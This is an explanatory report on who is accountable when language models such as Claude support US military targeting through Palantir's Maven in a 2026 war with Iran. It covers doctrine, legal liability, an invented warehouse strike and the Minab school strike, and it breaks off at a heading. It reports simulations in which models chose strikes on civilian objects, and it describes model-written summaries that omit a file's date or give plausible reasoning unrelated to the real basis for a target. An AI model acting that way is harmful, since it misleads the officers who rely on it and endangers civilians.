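# Accountability for AI-supported military targeting and for language models in national security departments

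## How do language models take part in targeting, and what does accountability require?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking those targets and matching a weapon or other means to each. Since late 2024 the US government has run general-purpose language models on the classified networks where much of this work takes place. These are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text and not built for any single task, that can answer questions and summarise, rank or draft material on request. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used one such model, Anthropic's Claude. Officers reached it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and manages targets.

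Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target, but software may have found the target, ranked it and supplied the summary that the person read. When the target turns out to be a school, as at Minab on the first day of the war, it is not obvious how to divide responsibility between the officer and the people who built the software and supplied its data. The division depends on what the software does at each step.

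### The steps of a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the targeting doctrine for American forces. Its cycle has six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results, and staffs can work on several at once. Legal advice is not a separate phase. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites a simpler version from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* that gives the lawyer a separate step, which makes it easier to see who does what.

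The cycle opens with the commander's guidance, which sets out the aims, priorities, criteria for identifying a target, and any delegation of the power to validate targets and approve the final list. Investigators would want to see that delegation first. A language model can help with the reading and drafting at this stage, where image recognition has no role. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*).

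Next, analysts find targets and check them. They study how the enemy's forces fit together, pick out the parts that matter, and compare candidates with a no-strike list of places such as schools. Subordinate commands then submit nominations, which are proposed targets with supporting evidence. Image recognition is used mostly at this stage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer-vision models scan satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Maven's algorithms in 2024 reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow.

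Language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS relays his account, which he gave to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* is a history of the programme. A detection can show that a building is there, but neither it nor the model's analysis establishes what the building is for. Information about who uses it comes from databases that people have to keep current, and an outdated entry can pass through every later step uncorrected.

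A specialist called a weaponeer then matches targets with munitions. Maven has an algorithm for the related job of choosing what will deliver the strike. It ranks the available aircraft or other assets, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites the *Guardian* as reporting that Palantir's system also recommends specific weapons, taking into account stockpiles and past performance against similar targets. None of this requires a language model, though one could let a planner ask for the options in ordinary English.

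Legal review comes next or happens at the same time. A military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the commander decides. Image recognition contributes only the picture to the legal question. According to The Decoder, the *Guardian* also reported that the system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. "Automated reasoning" could mean a checklist written in code or a memo drafted by a language model. The difference matters a good deal because the author of a checklist can trace how it failed, which may not be possible with a fluent memo.

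At approval, the commander or a delegate accepts the list, and operations staff turn it into orders for units. Neither kind of software approves anything. But an officer with hundreds of nominations to review will rely more on rankings and summaries than on the raw imagery, so a language model may have the most influence at this step, even though its formal role is smallest here.

Units then plan and carry out the strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch it on a video feed. Afterwards staff assess the damage. Maven also has software for this, which Defense One notes predates language models. A language model can draft the report. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and tested it on a few documents. They judged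 such models best suited to summarising and drafting. They also got different answers when they repeated a conversation on another day, and they called this inconsistency a major concern for any application.

All of this describes deliberate targeting, where there is time to put a target into a plan. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, and requires the same judgements in much less time.

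### What Claude did inside Maven

Published accounts differ on Claude's part in the Iran campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Defense One, following Joshi, reports that Claude did not directly give targeting recommendations. It describes Claude as an add-on that helped other modules and models work together, and as a sophisticated interface for the human operator.

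In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the most concrete description of how Claude fits into the Pentagon's systems. Kahn compared Claude to a chatbot and said it sits "on top" of existing software and appears only in certain tightly controlled places. According to Kahn, it could not trigger a weapon because it has no connection to "effectors", the military term for whatever acts on the world, such as a weapon command.

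These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Decoder's summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting attributes the suggested targets, coordinates and ranking to the Maven system as a whole, of which Claude was one component. A model that summarizes and arranges other components' output can shift an officer's attention without nominating any targets itself. Nobody seems to dispute Kahn's point that Claude launched no strikes, but that doesn't settle how far Claude shaped what the people launching them believed. Palantir's March 2026 examples, which CSIS describes, include agents that took in drone detections and recommended next steps, so the software can do more than what Joshi describes Claude doing. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

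### Who runs which layer

At least five parties help produce an answer that an officer reads on a classified screen. The supplier, here Anthropic, trains the model. A cloud host, Amazon Web Services in the original 2024 arrangement, runs it on secure servers. The integrator, Palantir, builds it into the platform through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Government agencies own the data; Manson counted 179 sources in CENTCOM's version of Maven in 2024. The operator types the question.

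A language model normally receives secret information along with each question rather than learning it in training. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Software searches a walled-off library that holds only documents the user has clearance to see, then passes the relevant details to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. A wrong answer can therefore come from an outdated document, a search that missed the right one, a model that misrepresented a good one, or a badly worded question, and different organisations are responsible for each. German adds that operators often set such systems to erase questions and answers when a session ends, which protects secrets but destroys the records an investigator would ask for. He was describing secure systems in general, not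 Maven in particular.

The model can also be replaced while the interface stays the same. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Kahn worried that users would keep checking for Claude's habitual mistakes while its replacement made new ones. She expected a slightly higher risk at first of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An inquiry into a strike would therefore have to establish which model was running that day.

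The United States classifies sensitive information as confidential, secret or top secret, and the Defense Information Systems Agency sorts cloud systems into "impact levels" by the information they may hold. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Fewer outsiders can examine what happened on a system as its level rises.

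### From drone video to eight companies

*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes Project Maven as starting in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts cope with the large volume of drone footage. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms sent to Somalia analyzed each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Opinion improved when an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

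Google, Maven's first big technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over the user interface that became the Maven Smart System. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that, by the 2023–2024 exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller staff also meant that far fewer people looked at any given target.

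Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for those networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of their models. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) puts Anthropic's agreement at $200 million. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for unclassified work, and more than 1.3 million of its personnel used it within five months.

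On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, was not included. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as growth from one authorised vendor to eight. That is right as a count of companies, but it overstates the increase in models, since Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. The starting figure of one is also not quite right, because the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military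 scenarios.

A March 2026 memo from Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven permanent as a program of record, meaning it was formally approved and had its own place in the budget. By September every US combatant command was using it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that it had spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting data.

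### How fast the war in Iran moved

Writers on the war have repeated a few tempo figures so often that the thing counted has tended to change along the way.

The first figure comes from CENTCOM. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) used military fact sheets and statements for its total of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first day, which covers every kind of weapon. Kane and Chaudhry turn this into a different and doubtful claim, that Claude and Maven generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staffs are to begin targeting well before hostilities, and Joshi describes intelligence staff building a database of thousands of possible targets before anyone writes the war plan. Much of the target list therefore probably existed before the first day. Manson,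 who has reported on Maven's use in the campaign, said the total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

The comparisons with earlier wars are also doubtful. CSIS calls the first-day figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States fought without Maven. The two claims are hard to reconcile if both refer to strikes carried out.

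The second figure, 13,000 in 38 days, also comes from CENTCOM, whose *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 6 April lists more than 13,000 "targets struck". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later repeated the number at a conference. Breaking Defense and Kane and Chaudhry report it as a number of strikes, but targets and strikes are different units, since one target can take several weapons and one aircraft can hit several targets. The fact sheet for 28 March lists targets struck and combat flights separately, each above 11,000.

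The total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day, but the pace was faster at first. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* reports that the command passed 5,000 within ten days, which leaves an average of somewhat under 300 a day for the rest. The total does not show whether the targets were the right ones. The White House maintained that all of them were legitimate military targets, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that *The New York Times* and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

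The figure of 5,000 targets in a day comes from Manson, and GZERO Media (2026) gives it as a processing capacity, up from about 1,000 a day before language models were integrated. It appears to be the same estimate that CSIS takes from Manson's book, where an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. Kane and Chaudhry write that Maven has accelerated targeting to "5,000 in a single day", which readers could easily mistake for a report of what happened in Iran. By CENTCOM's count, striking 5,000 targets took more than a week.

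If the estimate is sound, the system can propose targets many times faster than American forces struck them in Iran, and the main limit becomes the time people have to check them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. A rate of 5,000 targets a day works out to one every 17 seconds, but because many people work in parallel, that average is a poor guide to how long an officer looked at any one target, which is the figure that would matter in an inquiry.

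The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that daily use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model takes in and puts out, and that peak daily use had risen by 4,425 percent. People were plainly using the models heavily during the war, but these figures do not show how much of the text had to do with choosing targets and how much with logistics or slides.

### What it means to be accountable

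Holding someone accountable for a strike requires attribution, explanation, consequence and remedy. A person or body must be identifiable as responsible and must give reasons for what they did. If the reasons are bad, they must face a consequence, such as discipline, prosecution or the loss of a contract. The people harmed must receive a remedy, which may be acknowledgement, compensation or a correction that protects others from the same harm.

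Under Air Force doctrine, targeting is a command function, and the commander's guidance records who may approve what. That identifies who holds authority but not the source of an error, which may lie in an intelligence agency's database, in Palantir's ranking or in the model. Responsibility for the technology is also divided. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, the chief digital and AI officer has principal responsibility for AI across the department, while the military services and agencies carry out the policy on responsible use.

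Language models add a particular difficulty to explaining why a target was proposed. Doctrine expects a nomination to include the reasoning that links the target to the effect the commander wants. If a model drafted that reasoning, the text may be plausible but have little to do with why the target was proposed. An officer who approved the nomination can then repeat the reasoning honestly without explaining the choice of target.

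Consequences can fall on officers, agencies and companies, but not on software. Remedy depends less on understanding the technology than the other parts of accountability do. A family in Minab needs the United States to acknowledge the strike and make amends, and the government can do both before anyone works out which component failed.

Oversight comes before a decision, when an analyst validates a label, a lawyer advises and a commander can refuse. Audit comes after it, when somebody else reconstructs what happened and judges it. In doctrine, the damage assessment at the end of the targeting cycle is meant to measure whether the operation was effective. That does not make it an audit, since a strike can destroy exactly the building it was aimed at and still be a disaster. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, argued to O'Connor that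 the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides. Without that check, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis is right that faster oversight does not make up for missing audit, but the two depend on each other, since an auditor can only work from what the decision-makers left behind.

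Law and policy on military AI mostly address autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. By Kahn's description, Maven and Claude are instead decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center considers even that test loose, because broad human input into where and how to use the weapon may satisfy it. Software that ranks a thousand target nominations for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, so it can go into service without having to pass the test.

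## Who is legally responsible when an AI-supported strike is unlawful?

Since Maven and the language models inside it count as decision-support systems, the ordinary law of targeting applies to their use. That law places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and it makes no special provision for an officer who relied on a machine-written summary. When an attack breaks the law, there are four ways to hold someone accountable: prosecute the individuals involved, prosecute a commander for failing to control them, hold the state responsible, or sue the companies.

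### What planners and commanders must do

The fullest statement of the law is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such and, under the rule of proportionality, any attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". As precautions, Article 57 requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

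The United States has never ratified the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that a state in that position may have to turn to customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) treats both the protocol's definition of a military objective and its precautions as custom. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, cites Rule 15 of the Red Cross's study of custom for the precautions. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding.

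The Pentagon has changed its position on the presumption of civilian status. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a school or a house is being used for a military purpose must presume that it is not. An earlier edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted by Lawfare, denied that customary international law contained this presumption. According to the Department of Defense, the 2023 revision describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Neither version helps much against an error in a summary, because the presumption applies only when someone is in doubt, and a fluent, undated paragraph gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

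Lawyers judge a commander on what could be known at the time. The rule goes back to the 1948 trial of General Lothar Rendulic, who was accused of needlessly devastating northern Norway. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The 2023 DoD manual requires a decision made "in good faith based on the information available at the time". The commander's belief must be honest and genuine, but the manual sets no fixed standard of proof. The Lieber Institute's commentary, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, argues that international law also requires the decision-maker to consider all relevant and *reasonably* available information.

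That adverb matters much for a platform that draws on as many sources as Maven does. If the available information is only what reached the commander's screen, the commander has an excuse when a model leaves out a crucial fact. If it is whatever the staff could have called up in a few minutes, the platform makes the mistake harder to excuse. Bo (2026) takes the more demanding view in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, arguing that such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data, so failing to configure them properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

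### An invented case

Suppose an American command is planning strikes in the second week of a war. An intelligence agency's nine-year-old file lists a warehouse as a munitions store, but a textile workshop took over the building six years ago. Recent satellite images on the same network show the workshop's sign and delivery vans. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the candidate targets in the district. The software retrieves the old file, and the model writes that the warehouse "is used to store munitions", leaving out the file's date. The analyst, who has dozens of summaries to get through, passes the nomination on without opening the file. A military lawyer reads the same summary and sees no legal objection. Neither they nor the commander know that the building is now a workshop. The commander approves the target, and a missile kills 31 workers.

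The strike was probably unlawful under either of two views of distinction, though it is much less clear that anybody committed a crime. On Orenstein's account, distinction is an objective obligation, so the target must actually be a military objective, and a sincere but negligent belief that it is one does not make the attack lawful afterwards. The United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which a reasonable belief is enough. Whether the belief was reasonable depends on the precautions the planners took. The building could not move, they had time, and newer images were available, so relying on a nine-year-old file is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible".

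### Prosecuting individuals

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian objects, and its Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. The United States has not joined the treaty, though most of its allies have. The US war crimes statute also requires intent and exempts collateral damage from a lawful attack. Orenstein, a retired Army lawyer, concludes that a targeting error caused by outdated database entries falls well short of the Rome Statute's threshold if nobody in the chain knew the truth.

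Bo takes a stricter view, agreeing that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime but arguing that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so plain that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk. The point about evidence is sound, since prosecutors usually have to prove a state of mind from conduct. But the conclusion seems too strong for people who simply never looked. Someone who suspects that a file is out of date and decides not to open it has accepted a risk, but it is carelessness if the thought never occurred to them.

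Courts also differ over whether accepting a risk is enough. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Article 30 of the Rome Statute is usually read as requiring at least an awareness that the harm will follow in the ordinary course of events. If the analyst in the invented case had noticed the file's date, felt uneasy and sent the nomination up anyway, the Yugoslav tribunal's test might support a conviction where the Rome Statute's would not.

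On the facts as given, there is no war crime under either test, partly because a language model wrote the summary. An analyst writing it by hand would have had the old page open, with its date at the top. When software does the reading, the person most likely to notice the problem doesn't see the date. Everyone after that point holds an honest belief, which defeats the charge.

American military law has a lesser offence that fits better, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They need not prove intent to hit a civilian building. Orenstein considers this the realistic charge. He reads joint doctrine as requiring targeting staff to review intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept a database label. On that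 reading, the analyst in the invented case could face a court-martial.

The defence would reply that the department had issued the software for this purpose. The case against the analyst is strong if unit procedures required analysts to open the underlying file. If the procedures allowed them to rely on the summary alone, the negligence lies with whoever wrote the procedures, and the charge against the analyst may fail. Article 92 also applies only to people subject to military law, so it would normally not cover a civilian at the agency who had not updated the entry for six years. The commander relied on a staff and a lawyer, as commanders ordinarily do, and is the least likely to face a charge unless there had been some warning.

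### Command responsibility

A commander who approves an unlawful strike is directly responsible for that decision. Command responsibility instead covers the failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. For this, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crimes or refer them for prosecution.

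Orenstein says a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but the Rome Statute applies that stricter test to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known". That standard is close to negligence, so command responsibility seems at first to be the most promising way to hold senior officers responsible.

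Command responsibility still fails in the invented case, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and the analyst has not committed one. The model cannot take the analyst's place, since software cannot commit a crime and is not a subordinate in the legal sense. Suppose the commander had received three reports that month of summaries presenting old files as current, and had done nothing. That would be a serious failure of command. It would make the commander's own approval look negligent or even reckless, and it could support a charge of dereliction, but Article 28 would still not apply. As software takes over more of the work between the database and the commander, there are fewer people whose crimes could make the commander responsible under that article.

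### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out this test in articles adopted in 2001. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are organs of the state, so their conduct counts as the state's even when they exceed their instructions. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, makes a warring state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations of the rules annexed to the convention.

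Holding the United States responsible doesn't require identifying a guilty person. Because the United States fired the missile, it makes no difference whether the error began with the agency, the analyst or a company's model. State responsibility is therefore the most secure basis for liability, and the one AI complicates least. The open question is whether there was a breach at all, which is where the American good-faith qualifier matters. If Washington persuaded a tribunal that relying on the summary was reasonable, the United States would have broken no obligation and would owe no compensation.

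This responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government in American courts for some wrongs, but it excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. The workers' families would therefore depend on diplomacy.

Diplomacy does sometimes lead to payment. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families of the dead and to the injured, describing the payment as voluntary, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building. China had much more power to insist on payment than most people whose homes or workplaces an air force destroys by mistake.

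### Suing the companies

Criminal law hardly applies to the companies. The Rome Statute covers only natural persons, and an executive can be convicted of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The remaining option is to sue for damages, and American contractors have relied on two defences in such suits.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaces a state-law claim over a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier had warned the government of the dangers. The defence generally fails if the item was sold off the shelf, which the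 Court called a stock model, or if the specifications did not mention the feature that caused the harm.

A general-purpose language model is much more like the off-the-shelf item than the hatch. Suppliers train these models for the public, and a military customer is very unlikely to have specified how one will handle the date on a file. The integrator may have a stronger defense. If the Pentagon had ordered two-line summaries with no dates, and the integrator had warned of the risk and then built what the Pentagon ordered, *Boyle* would probably protect it. A supplier that knew its model tended to present old information as current, and did not warn the Pentagon, would fail the condition about warnings.

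The other defence relies on the government's own immunity for combat, known as the combatant-activities exception. Several federal appeals courts had held that the exception also blocked claims against contractors working under military command. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the blast, sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the exception does not itself cover contractors, and that federal law did not displace a claim over conduct the military had neither ordered nor authorised. The majority reasoned that a suit could conflict with federal interests only where it challenges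 what can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, predicted that Fluor would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime choices. A language model's supplier would be even more likely to do so, since its best argument is that an officer should have checked the model's output. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could bar such suits over combat, as it has already done for contractors in atomic weapons testing.

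Two months later, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court closed a different route, the one that foreign victims had used most. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that the Chinese government used to find them and persecute them for their religious beliefs. The Court held that judges may not create new claims under the statute, which leaves at most the three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violation of safe conducts and infringement of the rights of ambassadors. It also held that a separate law on torture does not cover those who only aid and abet it. Cisco allegedly supplied technology that a government used to pick out people, which is much closer to an AI supplier's role than what Fluor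 did.

*Cisco* also led a court to overturn the best-known judgment against a military contractor. Three Iraqis whom guards had abused at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003 and 2004 sued CACI, the company that supplied interrogators there. Just Security reports that after 16 years of litigation, only the claims of conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment were left. A jury found CACI liable on both in 2024 and awarded each man $14 million. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. On rehearing in August, the court's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) reversed it because of *Cisco* and ordered the case dismissed. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the plaintiffs had argued that their claims corresponded to piracy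 because CACI had acted cruelly, for profit and without sovereign authority. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) announced on 30 November that the men had petitioned the Supreme Court to reinstate the award.

Even if the petition succeeds, it will not help the textile workers' families, because they cannot allege anything resembling piracy. They would have to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, which is more plausible after *Hencely* than it was a year ago. The wording of the summary was not a military decision, but a court could still dismiss the suit if it saw it as an attack on the military's decision to strike. The families would also have to show that the omitted date, rather than the analyst's failure to look, caused the deaths, even if the government withheld the evidence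 as a state secret.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In the invented case, then, a state is probably liable but hard to sue, an analyst may have neglected a duty, and a company might face a difficult civil claim. Nobody is guilty of the deaths. Philosophers had predicted something like this. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument has five steps:

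1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means that they can predict its behaviour and change it.
2. A machine that learns from data acts on rules that nobody wrote and that its makers cannot fully predict.
3. Neither the makers nor the users therefore control everything it does.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself, since it cannot suffer punishment in any meaningful sense.
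5. Waging war justly requires that somebody can answer for each death, so it is wrong to use a weapon that breaks this condition.

The usual reply is that a commander can be responsible for a tool's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake. It is enough that the commander knew the tool makes mistakes, had some idea how often, and used it anyway, just as an officer is responsible for sending out a scout with a poor record. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He thought that as machines become more autonomous, holding the officer responsible comes to mean blaming someone for events outside their control, which is unfair.

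For decision-support systems, the reply is the better argument. The model in the invented case was unpredictable in the way Matthias described, but it did not launch the strike. The analyst could have opened the file, and the commander could have asked how old it was. Both had some control, but neither used enough of it to meet the criminal law's test for culpability. This is a gap in culpability, and outdated maps caused it long before language models existed. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly describes AI as amplifying and entrenching existing failures more than adding a separate source of error.

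The weak point in the reply is its assumption that commanders choose their tools. Officials in Washington sign the contracts, and the integrator can replace one model with another without changing the interface. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran three models, all now dated, through 90 simulated crises. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall concludes that selecting a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If that is right, much of the responsibility belongs to procurement officials, to whom none of the criminal tests above would easily apply.

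In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that responsibility can fall on someone who had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused on operators whom the systems had left with confusing information and little time.

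The analyst in the invented case is an obvious candidate for prosecution. Article 92 applies more easily to the analyst than to anybody else, and a conviction would let the government describe the episode as human error. *The New York Times* reported that an internal inquiry into Minab described that strike in much the same way, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that human error is not so easily separated from systems that shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. None of this excuses the analyst, who had a duty to check. Elish's argument does give an inquiry a reason to continue after finding the analyst at fault, and to ask who let the file go out of date, who approved summaries without dates, and who decided how many nominations one person should handle in a shift. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer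 and disciplined six other people, including managers.

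## What happened at the Minab school, and who has answered for it?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, while children were in class. The case resembles that of the invented warehouse, because an American database described the building by its old use although newer satellite images showed what it had become. A Pentagon investigator submitted an initial report in April, but the department had not published it as of 23 October, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

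### The missiles and the dead

The weapon was the Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that usually flies to coordinates fixed in advance. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), President Trump first blamed Iran and then suggested that Iran had Tomahawks too, although it is not known to have any.

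Accounts differ on the number of missiles. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes one. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted two, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Middle East Eye quotes Iran's foreign ministry calling the strike a "double-tap", a term for hitting the same place twice, often to catch survivors and rescuers. Two missiles would not prove a double-tap, because planners often assign more than one to a building.

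Iranian officials have given several death tolls. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), but its separate figures of 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120. Many outlets call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, though these figures include boys. The authorities put the total at 168. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026), while Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave a toll of at least 165. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) uses the same figures.

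EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found 157 dead, 123 of them children. This is probably the best available count because it came months later, from a body independent of both governments. Reported death tolls vary by about twenty, but the detailed counts of children mostly fall between 119 and 123.

### What officials have acknowledged

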